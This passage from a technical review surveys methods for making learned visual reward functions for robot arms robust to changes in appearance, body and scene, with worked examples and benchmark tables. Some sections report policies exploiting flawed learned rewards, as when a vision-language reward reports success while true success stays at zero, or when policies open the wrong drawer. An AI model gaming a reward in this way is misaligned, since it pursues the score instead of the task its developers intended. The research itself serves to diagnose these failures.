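As a second test, researchers train a control policy on the true reward, with the same starting policy, algorithm, images and amount of practice. If only the policy with the learned reward behaves badly, the learned reward is responsible. On the physical arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and control policies did so in 10.0%, so Robometer accounts for only the 14.2-point difference.

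The control, a policy trained on the true reward, has to match how the developer uses the learned reward. Suppose the developer trains a policy in the old room and then moves it to the new one. If it and the control fail there in the same way, the learned reward may not be the cause, because neither policy was trained on the new images. If the developer instead trains the policy in the new room, the policy learns from the new images, but the reward function still has to score images unlike those it was trained on. Comparing this policy with a control also trained in the new room tests the learned reward directly.

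Examining the critic can also mislead researchers about the reward and the policy. Many training methods use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current image. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the critic gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. The policy did not quite follow the critic's estimates. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the estimates peaked just before it, but the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall.

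## Training the reward to ignore appearance

Developers who plan to use a reward function in another room can train it to give the same score when only the appearance changes. To do this, they need to know which differences between images are irrelevant. This information can come from artificial changes to the images, labels that name each image's domain, the order of frames in a video, or a record of who made each demonstration. If it leaves out some irrelevant differences, the reward still depends on appearance, but marking too many differences as irrelevant makes the reward ignore some that matter to the task.

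### Altered copies of the training images

Data augmentation changes the training images but not their labels, the network or the loss, so the result depends on how much the images change. In the gripper example, expert frames were (+1, +2) and non-expert frames were (−1, −2), and training gave the gripper twice the weight of the cube. If the developer randomly shifts the shade by up to 1 unit in either direction, dark grippers range from +1 to +3 and light ones from −3 to −1, so the shade still separates the two classes. The max-margin weights become (0.5, 0.5), and a failure with a dark gripper (logit +0.5) still scores above a lift with a light one (logit −0.5). With shifts of up to 2 units, the two ranges meet and the gripper's weight falls to zero.

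The developer therefore has to think of the right visual changes, make them large enough, and avoid changing anything the task depends on. If the task is to lift the red cube and not the orange one, for example, random colour changes would ruin the reward.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measures how much augmentation helps in a simulated two-dimensional world where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks. The augmentation combined small shifts and rotations of the image with noise and random colour changes. In each of eight tasks, such as moving a block to a corner or sorting blocks by colour, imitation methods learned from ten human demonstrations in a single scene. The researchers then changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives average scores over all tasks, where 1 matches a perfect demonstrator.

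| Test scene | GAIL, augmented | GAIL, plain | Copied policy, augmented | Copied policy, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Objects moved slightly | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Block shapes changed | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Block colours changed | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Objects placed anywhere | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With augmentation, GAIL lost almost nothing when the objects moved slightly. When the colours changed, it lost 0.45 with augmentation and 0.25 without, but it still scored higher with augmentation. Agents often froze or drove the wrong way when a block had an unfamiliar colour. Random colour changes in training barely helped the copied policies, whose gains from augmentation came almost entirely from the shifts and rotations. Training on several tasks at once exposed the networks to more colours but did not help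 either, perhaps because they used colour to tell the tasks apart.

In the last row, the robot has to move differently as well as handle a different image. In one task, the robot drove along much the same forward arc wherever it started. Toyer and colleagues conclude that standard methods produce invariance to a narrow range of perceptual changes but do not transfer to settings that require substantially different behaviour.

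These scores measure how well the policies performed and don't test the reward functions directly. GAIL's discriminator trained on altered images, but its policy did not, because training the policy on them made training unstable. The policy alone could therefore have caused the failures with new colours. A reward function that recognised a sorted set of blocks might still work in a new layout, where a developer could use it to train a new policy, but the benchmark results don't test this.

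Newer tools can change much more of an image. *AnyWorld* (2026) presents a video model that turns one recording of a person handling objects into videos with different robot bodies, camera movements and scenes. A reward function trained on such videos could learn from many more combinations of these features, as long as successes could still be told apart from failures.

### Removing information about the domain

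Developers who can record images in the target domain don't have to guess the alterations. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, used such images to train a discriminator for demonstrations filmed in a different-looking scene. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor F turns each image into a list of numbers. A first classifier, R, takes the features of two images four steps apart and predicts whether they show an expert, and this prediction becomes the agent's reward. A second classifier, D, takes the features of one image and predicts its domain. Training minimises

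error of R + λ × error of D,

except that the gradient from D changes sign when it reaches F. The updates therefore make D better at recognising the domain and change F so that recognising it becomes harder. If D relies on the gripper's shade, F's response to the shade shrinks. The number λ sets the strength of this effect.

The method also needs non-expert behaviour from the source domain. Without it, every source image shows an expert, so the labels "expert" and "source" coincide. In the gripper example, one failure with a dark gripper would remove the gripper's weight, just as one expert frame with a light gripper did.

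Non-expert images also affect what a domain classifier removes. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If images come equally often from two domains, a feature carries 1 bit about the domain if it always identifies it and 0 bits if it reveals nothing about it. The next table shows how much information the cube's position carries about the domain if experts always lift the cube and non-experts always fail.

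| Source images | Target images | Cube in the air, source and target | Information about the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Failing agent | 100% and 0% | 1 bit |
| Half experts, half non-experts | Failing agent | 50% and 0% | 0.31 bits |
| Non-experts | Non-experts | 0% and 0% | 0 bits |

The gripper's shade carries 1 bit of information about the domain in every row. In the first row, the cube identifies the domain just as well, so a method that removed all information about the domain would also remove information about the cube. In the last row, only the gripper differs between domains, so the method would only need to remove information about the gripper. TRAIL's constraining sets rely on the same idea.

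Stadie and colleagues apply the domain classifier to a mixture like the second row, so a strong penalty can remove task information early in training. Consistent with this, they found that when λ was too high, training destroyed information too quickly for the method to recover an accurate reward. The agent learned more slowly when λ was too low, and the features still depended on the domain.

With a suitable λ, agents in simulation learned reasonable policies for moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-joint arm, and balancing a pendulum. The camera angle differed by about 40 degrees between the domains in the point and arm tasks. In the pendulum task, only the pendulum's colour differed, because the method had failed when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues explain that the pendulum scene has no target point, so features that ignored the viewpoint contained too little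 information.

### Setting a limit above zero

The stated goal of third-person imitation is zero mutual information between features and domain, although the reversed gradient enforces this only loosely. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) show in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* that strict enforcement can prevent any learning. In their small example, an expert and an agent each provide 12 images. The expert is at the goal in 8 of its images, and the agent in 2. An image taken at the goal therefore comes from the expert's domain with probability 8/10, and any other image with probability 4/14. Being at the goal carries only 0.20 bits of information about the domain, but a limit of zero still excludes it, and no other feature shows whether the agent has succeeded.

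Cetin and Celiktutan's method, DisentanGAIL, limits how much information the image features may carry about the domain. The limit is 0.99 bits for images of the expert and agent, and 0.001 bits for images of random behaviour recorded in both domains. Additional networks estimate these quantities, and a penalty grows whenever an estimate exceeds its limit. Because a single estimator can miss some forms of domain information, the method uses two and takes the higher value.

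The first limit allows the task feature but is weak on its own. A gripper detector that is wrong once in a thousand frames carries 0.989 bits and would barely pass. Most of the protection against appearance has to come from the second limit, and the experiments support this. The policies received numerical states, so the images affected only the reward. In the table, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's performance.

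| Method | Reaching, camera tilted 14° | Pendulum, new colour |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Third-person imitation | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Third-person imitation, five times the practice | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DisentanGAIL's network with a domain classifier | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| DisentanGAIL, first limit only | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| DisentanGAIL, both limits | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On four harder tasks, where both colours and bodies differed, the full method scored 0.71 to 0.92, and the version with a domain classifier scored 0.49 to 0.75. Tightening the first limit made the features less informative about the true reward, as the 12-image example would suggest. All these scores are the best return reached so far in each run, so they would not show any later decline.

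The second limit fails if random behaviour makes more progress on the task in one domain than in the other. Suppose an arm moving randomly lifts the cube in 1% of source frames, and a longer arm moving randomly lifts it in 10% of target frames. Whether the cube is lifted then provides 0.03 bits of information about the domain, about thirty times the limit, so training would suppress this task feature along with the gripper features.

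### Rebuilding the image from separate features

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, found that the earlier methods left domain information in the features they learned. They plotted these features for a reaching task with a two-joint arm in the source domain and a three-joint arm in the target domain. With third-person imitation, the features of random behaviour formed separate groups for the two arms. With DisentanGAIL, the features of random target behaviour lay far from those of expert behaviour, even though some random movements should have resembled the expert's. On two of the tasks where the source and target had different numbers of joints, agents trained with earlier methods improved at first and then gradually got worse.

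D3IL uses images of expert and random behaviour from the source domain, and images of random behaviour from the target domain. Like DiTaR, it splits each image into two codes, one for the domain and one for the behaviour. An image generator must rebuild the image from both codes, so information removed from one code has to appear in the other. The generator can also combine the behaviour of a source expert with the appearance of the target domain, which produces an image of an expert in the target domain even though no expert acted there.

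Training adds two more checks. Translating a behaviour into the other domain and back should recover the original image, and encoding a generated image should recover the codes used to generate it. A generator could pass both checks and still translate incorrectly, by turning every lift into a failure in the other domain and every failure into a lift. The non-expert images discourage this swap because they carry the same label in both domains and mostly show failures.

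In a test that moved from a three-joint to a two-joint arm, training with only the basic classifiers gave a return of −10.7, where values closer to zero are better. Requiring that images could be rebuilt from their codes raised the return to −6.0, and requiring that they could also be recovered after the round trip raised it to −3.0. The remaining checks raised it to −2.6.

Choi and colleagues train a new discriminator on the behaviour codes of generated expert images and the agent's images, and use it as the reward. The feature model already has a behaviour classifier, but it separates experts from random behaviour, and a learning agent soon behaves better than random. Using that classifier instead lowered the return from 1,000 to 293 on one task and from −4.3 to −11.9 on another. The reward therefore needed suitable examples of worse behaviour as well as features that exclude appearance.

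In the most demanding test, a four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped maze, a task that a standard algorithm could not learn even with the true reward. The expert was a point moving through a similar maze. With D3IL, the robot reached the goal after about a million steps, while agents trained with the earlier methods never did. But D3IL has many loss terms to balance, and the feature model stays fixed while the policy learns. Its only images of skilled behaviour in the target domain are generated, so errors in them can persist. Choi and colleagues also note that they have no measure of how much two domains differ.

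More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) translated in the opposite direction, mapping the agent's images into the expert's domain. The agent's reward depends on how likely the mapped images are under a prediction model. The method is meant to handle differences in colour and body shape and the step from simulation to reality. Given only simulated expert videos, it produced meaningful rewards for images of a real robot. However, errors in the mapping would cause errors in the reward. If the mapping turned a dropped cube into a held one, the agent would be rewarded for dropping it.

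### Matching the stages of different videos

XIRL, which places matching stages of different videos close together, needs neither domain labels nor images of the target robot, only videos of several robot bodies that complete the same task. The training objective, *temporal cycle-consistency*, starts from frame t of video A, whose embedding is a_t. It finds a weighted average of video B's embeddings that favours the closest ones:

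ã = Σ α_k·b_k, with α_k proportional to exp(−‖a_t − b_k‖²).

It then returns to video A in the same way, giving frame k a weight β_k proportional to exp(−‖ã − a_k‖²). The weighted average frame position is μ = Σ β_k·k, and the loss is (μ − t)².

Suppose the network gives the three frames of a gripper's video the values 0, 2 and 4. A stick-shaped robot goes through the same stages, but the network adds 6 for its shape, giving 6, 8 and 10. The stick frame closest to the gripper's first frame has the value 6, and the gripper frame closest to 6 is the third, so the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. If the network stops adding 6, matching a frame to the other video and back returns almost exactly to the same frame, and the loss is close to zero. An offset of 0.5 would also produce very little loss, so the values can still depend somewhat on the robot's shape.

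Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a flat sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three blocks into a zone. The four bodies were three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The long stick could sweep all the blocks together, while the gripper often moved them one at a time. The researchers trained the reward on three bodies and used it to train an agent with the fourth. XIRL's reward transferred significantly better than the other learned rewards they tested. A reward learned from real videos of people pushing an object also helped a simulated arm learn faster than it did with the true reward alone, but they did not train a policy on a physical robot.

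All these demonstrations succeeded. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) repeated the sweeping experiment with videos in which agents delivered different numbers of blocks. The policy trained on XIRL's reward could not bring even one block close to the zone. The researchers had supplied correct images of the finished task, so a wrong goal point was not the cause. They suspect the alignment, because matching the last frame of a failure with the last frame of a success would teach the network to recognise the end of a video. In one failed episode, the reward still jumped near the end.

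Ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of the collapse. On unseen episodes of the held-out body, XIRL ordered 84% of pairs correctly after training on successes and 75% after training on mixed videos. When Mattson and colleagues first sorted the mixed videos into groups of similar quality and aligned them only within each group, accuracy fell to 71%, but the trained policies were much better. They grouped the videos using the true reward in place of human ratings, so this fix requires information that the videos alone do not provide. The resulting policies still did worse than those trained on XIRL's reward from successful videos.

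### Comparing several sources of demonstrations

To apply the causal-invariance penalty to a discriminator, Ovinnikov and colleagues add up the following quantity over all sources of demonstrations e:

loss_e + λ × (slope of loss_e with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Here w is a number that multiplies the discriminator's score. If the slope is zero, making the scores more or less confident would not improve the fit to that source. The penalty therefore favours features for which the same level of confidence fits every source.

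Suppose the data come from two laboratories. A cube detector agrees with the expert label 80% of the time in both. The gripper's shade agrees 95% of the time in the first and 65% in the second, which is also 80% overall. On the pooled data, each feature alone gives the same loss, with logits of +1.39 and −1.39. For the cube detector, this confidence is right in both laboratories, so the slopes are zero. For the gripper's shade, it is too low in the first laboratory and too high in the second, and the squared slopes add up to 0.09, so the penalty favours the cube detector.

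The penalty only works if the misleading relationship varies between sources. If every laboratory used dark grippers for experts and light ones for non-experts, gripper color would predict the label equally well everywhere, and the penalty would not discourage the reward function from relying on it.

The tests changed the physics of simulated robots, not their appearance. The "experts" were versions of a trained policy with noise added to their actions. When the researchers altered body mass, a walking robot trained on the unpenalised reward had a return of −3. A general penalty on abrupt changes in the reward raised this to 3,388, and the causal penalty raised it to 4,163. On a hopping robot, the three returns were 78, 3,383 and 3,335. Most of the gain in these two cases therefore did not require a record of which expert produced each demonstration. The best λ also differed between robots,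 which Ovinnikov and colleagues call the method's main limitation. They compared settings by their true returns, which a developer with only demonstrations would not have.

### New scenes combined with new bodies

Claims that a method works in a new domain without further training depend on what the researchers held out of training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates new scenes from new bodies and notes that a recent model, V-JEPA 2-AC, works in new scenes only with a type of robot it was trained on. A stricter test would train on videos of human hands in a laboratory and a kitchen, and of a robot only in the laboratory, then test the robot in the kitchen. The robot and the kitchen would both be familiar, but the combination would be new. XIRL's tests on a sweeping task held out bodies in an unchanged scene, so they don't cover this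 case.

The type of variation recorded also matters. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), policies that learned from one additional robot body filmed by two cameras outperformed policies that learned from four additional bodies filmed by one camera. With two cameras, going from one additional body to four raised success only from 58.3% to 58.9%. If reward functions behave the same way, a developer with a limited budget would gain more from a second camera than from a second robot.

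## Using people and language to say what matters

A developer who can't list the irrelevant differences between two rooms may still be able to say what matters for the task. People can do this through rankings, as in RAPL, or by teaching a relevant quantity directly, grading behaviour that the demonstrations left out, or describing the goal in words. These methods add information that further training on the same demonstrations cannot. But the system still has to detect the relevant objects and events in the image, and that detection can fail in a new room.

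### Teaching one feature at a time

A demonstration combines everything a person cares about in one movement. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) first teach the robot each relevant feature, then how to weigh the features against each other. Their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), uses *feature traces*. For example, to teach a robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, a person holds the robot's arm over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels safe. A network learns from pairs of states in the trace to give the earlier state a higher value, using the same formula as Brown and colleagues' ranking method.

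A trace of 31 states, the average in the experiments, provides 465 such pairs. A second term in the loss makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then learns a weight for each feature from a few demonstrations or physical corrections.

Traces protect against anything that stays constant while the person teaches. Suppose someone teaches the lift feature by lowering a raised cube with a dark gripper. In the two-feature model, the cube feature falls from +1 to −1 while the shade stays at +2. The shade cancels out of every comparison, so if its weight starts at zero, it stays there. The arm's shadow would not cancel, because it moves with the cube. Bobu and colleagues had this problem even without images. When the network received all 97 numbers describing the joints and objects, it often relied on spurious correlations, so they reduced the input to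 36 numbers and trained each feature on either positions or orientations.

On tasks that combined two or three features, FERL came closer to the true reward than a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. An expert who knew the algorithm gave the traces on a physical arm. FERL used up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the network received up to 30 demonstrations. On a task with one simple feature, the network also learned a good reward once it had enough data.

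Twelve non-experts, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature, theirs still produced better rewards than an expert's demonstrations did, but this advantage disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from their features. The competing method had the advantage of learning from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, though an expert also provided the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights.

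FERL can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence in those features is proportional to

1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²).

If the person pushes with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, the value is about 1. If a strength of 1 would have been enough, the value is 0.04, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

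This approach takes human effort for every feature, and people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Bobu and colleagues leave images to future work. With images, a lift feature taught only on a dark tablecloth could still change sign on a pale one, so the person would need to give traces on both.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

Another way to fill gaps in the data is to generate the missing behaviour and ask a person to judge it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. It uses one model of possible starting scenes and another that predicts what each action leads to. With these it searches for the imagined episode τ that maximises

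J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how plausible the models find the episode, J(τ) is how useful a label would be, and λ sets the balance. There are four versions of J. They favour episodes on which several copies of the reward model disagree, episodes with high predicted reward, episodes with low predicted reward, and episodes unlike any labelled so far. The second kind can expose failures that the reward model scores highly before any agent exploits them.

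The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. In a navigation task, these labels were worth 1, −10 and 0. A step with a 60% probability of being good, 10% of being unsafe and 30% of being neutral would get a reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

In that task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training and next to it in the test. Reward models trained on behaviour from the training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents never succeeded in the test. ReQueST detected all of them, and its agent avoided the trap. Because the demonstrations had led up and to the right towards the goal, the reward model also gave high scores to positions beyond it, until the simulated user labelled them neutral in response to an early query.

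When the navigation test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods. Its advantage in this task came from covering states that the training environment rarely produced.

When the gripper changes, a useful query would show a lift with a light gripper. In the two-feature example, one correct label for such a frame was enough to correct the reward model. But if every copy of the model had learned to rely on the gripper, they would all give the same wrong answer, and a search for disagreement would miss this query.

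The generator must also be able to draw the new scene. In a test with handwritten digits, the classifier had to recognise 0 to 4, while the training environment showed only 5 to 9. ReQueST did much better than methods restricted to that environment, but its image generator had trained on all ten digits. A generator trained only in one room would lack comparable information about another room. The only test with both images and a sequence of actions, a car-racing game, used the same starting conditions in training and testing. ReQueST still did better there, mostly because the simpler methods' queries lacked variety and rarely showed unsafe driving.

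The generated queries can also be unrealistic. The navigation task needed λ = 0, which allowed queries that the agent could not have reached from its starting point. In the racing game, loosely constrained queries became incomprehensible, and the strictest setting worked best. A program with access to the true reward gave all the labels, so the experiments don't show how accurately people would label imperfect generated images.

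### Putting the goal into words

Language can connect objects that look nothing alike. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a language model compares demonstrations with other trajectories from the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and writes a short statement of the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". The model receives the demonstrations and other trajectories as numbers, for example distances to objects, with a description of each number.

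In a new scene, the language model uses this statement to decide which objects can stand in for those in training. If the robot learned to pack a paintbrush, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, while a toothbrush becomes a "distractor". The system then applies the original reward function to the translated scene:

new reward(τ) = old reward(f(τ)),

where f replaces the objects and leaves the robot's position unchanged. The reward function needs no retraining.

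Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects. They measured how often each reward function scored the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Methods that matched objects by appearance or wording confused a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush, and a diamond ring with a paper one. A language model rejected many relevant objects when it mapped them without a statement of intent. This is good evidence that the statement of intent helped, because the rest of the procedure was the same.

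The statement can still be wrong. Packing a paintbrush also fits the intent "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. If the demonstration includes no object on which the two intents differ, it can't show which one is right, so the language model's choice is a guess based on common sense. Amin and colleagues note that the model's statements vary in how general they are, and that the method doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

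They also argue that the dissimilarity between objects limits the error from replacing one with another, provided that the reward changes smoothly with similarity. But their implementation treats each match as either perfect or absent. If the language model wrongly matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, the implementation records zero dissimilarity, so the limit doesn't reflect the mistake.

GIFT removes one visual error, the failure to recognise that a new object plays a familiar role. It doesn't address changes in lighting or camera angle, because the experiments supplied the objects' names. Even the appearance-based method compared generated pictures of the objects rather than camera images of the scene. The test on a physical Franka arm, where GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone, also provided object descriptions. If a camera system mistook a toothbrush in shadow for a paintbrush,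 GIFT would reward packing the toothbrush.

### One video, several instructions

Vision-language models take images directly, so a developer can give one a video and an instruction and ask how well the robot did. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score the end of an episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most of their videos came from collections that contain only successes, so they created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction.

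Lee and colleagues use a method they call *counterfactual relabelling*, which pairs a video with instructions that the robot did not fully carry out. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" describes a task that is only partly done, and "clean the pot" describes one that the robot never attempted. One model describes the video and plans instructions for scores 1 to 4, a second writes the instructions, and the first checks the results. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks.

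Relabelling weakens the link between appearance and success. The same frames score 5 under one instruction and 1 under another, so a model cannot predict the score from the table, the lamp and the gripper alone. Cutting a video short has a similar effect, because the finished and unfinished versions show the same room.

To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model on different mixtures of data and calculated the average distance between predicted and correct scores. The error was 0.845 with all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without any manufactured failures. The model's error before this training was 1.032, so training on the last mixture, which had many successes and only one collection of real failures, made it worse.

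The next table compares RoboReward with general models from 2025 on 2,831 videos whose labels people had checked. If all five scores were equally common, always guessing 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error | Error on RoboArena, which includes real failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
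| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the base of RoboReward-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped create and filter the labels and because the human checkers saw its reasoning. Error also varied widely between collections, which the averages don't show. RoboReward-8B's error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On a set of household tasks, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.317 for GPT-5 mini.

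This benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of visual changes. The test tasks were new to RoboReward, but its training data included videos from every collection in the test, so the robots and rooms had often appeared in training.

It also gives no separate error for confusing one object with another of the same kind. For scores of 3 and 4, the relabelling instructions forbid switching to a different instance of the target object. For a score of 1, they suggest a completely different object, and they never call for a similar one, such as the drawer next to the correct one. As with Robometer, a model trained on such data could learn to recognise the kind of task without checking which object the task description names. This may help explain why RoboReward's average scores for the correct and wrong drawers were equal in *CriticHack*.

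### A perfect score for a closed drawer

Lee and colleagues then used these models as rewards for a physical WidowX arm. Each policy started from the same weak policy and trained for 6,000 steps. The table shows success in 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
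| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained specifically on robot data, but it made errors that a person would easily notice. It gave a score of 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and fell to the side of the drawer, which stayed closed, and a 2 to a video in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 to an episode that ended with the toy monkey hanging above the towel.

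Lee and colleagues asked the same model to describe these videos. It identified the box, its handle and even the label on a can in the background. But for the video of the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. The researchers suggest the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. This error concerns contact and movement, so better object recognition would not correct it. The three videos are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

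### Rewriting the instruction

Some false positives come from a vague instruction, and a developer can reduce them without retraining the model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* introduces Demo2Reward, which rewrites the instruction using three to ten demonstrations. A failure on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg motivated the method. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL often reported success before the task was complete, sometimes when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

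Demo2Reward cuts each demonstration into clips that end at successive frames, and a person marks whether the task is complete at the end of each clip. A second vision-language model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, then proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it increases

share of incomplete clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of complete clips judged correctly.

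The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. These were the results for placing a can:

| Clips that the model judged complete | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete | 100% | 68.8% |
| Task incomplete | 26.1% | 0% |

The objective rises from 0.749 to 1.007, although the model now misses almost a third of the successes. An instruction that never led to a reward would score 1, nearly as high, and the search can get stuck on such an instruction. The researchers therefore ran ten searches and kept the best result.

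Rewritten instructions improved success by up to 40% on simulated tasks. When a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, they raised success after about 100 episodes by 20% over the original instruction, about matching a hand-written success test. The extra work happens before policy training, so it doesn't slow training down.

However, the negative examples are all unfinished parts of successful demonstrations. The model can learn from them not to reward a lift before the can is in place, but they include no dropped cans or wrong objects. The table's count of zero false positives also comes from the clips used to choose the instruction, so a new policy's behaviour could still produce some.

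Rewritten instructions can also depend on how the scene looks. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looked different when it lined up with the gripper. Calling it red matched the model's errors in the original scene, but a new lamp could change those errors. The researchers warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change between the demonstrations and policy training, and suggest using several camera views.

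In the same experiments, policies trained on RoboReward's scores never succeeded on four simulated tasks, while the original instruction led to some successes. RoboReward had been trained only on videos of real robots, so the simulated graphics may have contributed to the failures. Its graded scores might also have rewarded incomplete attempts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

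### Checking the grasp before rewarding the next stage

A developer can also withhold the reward until the robot has completed a necessary step. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to divide expert videos into stages, such as approaching, grasping, moving and placing. Smaller networks then learn to recognise the current stage k and the progress p within it. With K stages, numbered from 0, the reward before the task is complete is

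R = k/K + p/K.

Halfway through the third of four stages, this gives 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Completing the task gives 1.

Two checks guard against unfamiliar images. In the first, a network trained on expert videos reconstructs the recent frames, and a large error resets the stage to 0. The second measures how far the image's features are from those of expert frames. As this distance grows, the method relies more on the progress of the most similar expert frames, and beyond a threshold it sets progress to 0. For tasks that involve grasping, another network must also detect a stable grasp before the reward can advance to the next stage.

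When Yang and colleagues removed the grasp check in two simulated tasks, the reward advanced too early. Agents often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The gripper fills only a small part of the image, so a network that processes the whole scene can easily fail to detect whether the gripper is holding anything. The check fixes this error, but someone has to know that grasping is the step to verify.

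With all the checks, agents succeeded in 96% of attempts at pulling a cube, 94% at pushing it and 63% at picking it up. A hand-written reward did about as well on pulling and pushing but reached 96% on picking up. The method needed 30 expert demonstrations per simulated task, and it suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order.

The checks for unfamiliar images could prevent a ranking reversal in a new room. But if a new lamp made every image look unfamiliar, good and bad attempts would both get a reward of 0 until the task was complete, so the agent would have no guidance before then. If the change was too small to cross the thresholds, the stage and grasp networks could still give wrong outputs.

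Yang and colleagues did not test such a change in isolation. In their experiments with a physical arm, they trained the reward on ten successful videos per task and tested it on five more, along with several failures. The learned reward rose during successes and stayed low during failures, such as when the robot dropped an object. Two rewards based on similarity to a goal image kept giving positive scores during failures. They did not train a policy on the physical arm.
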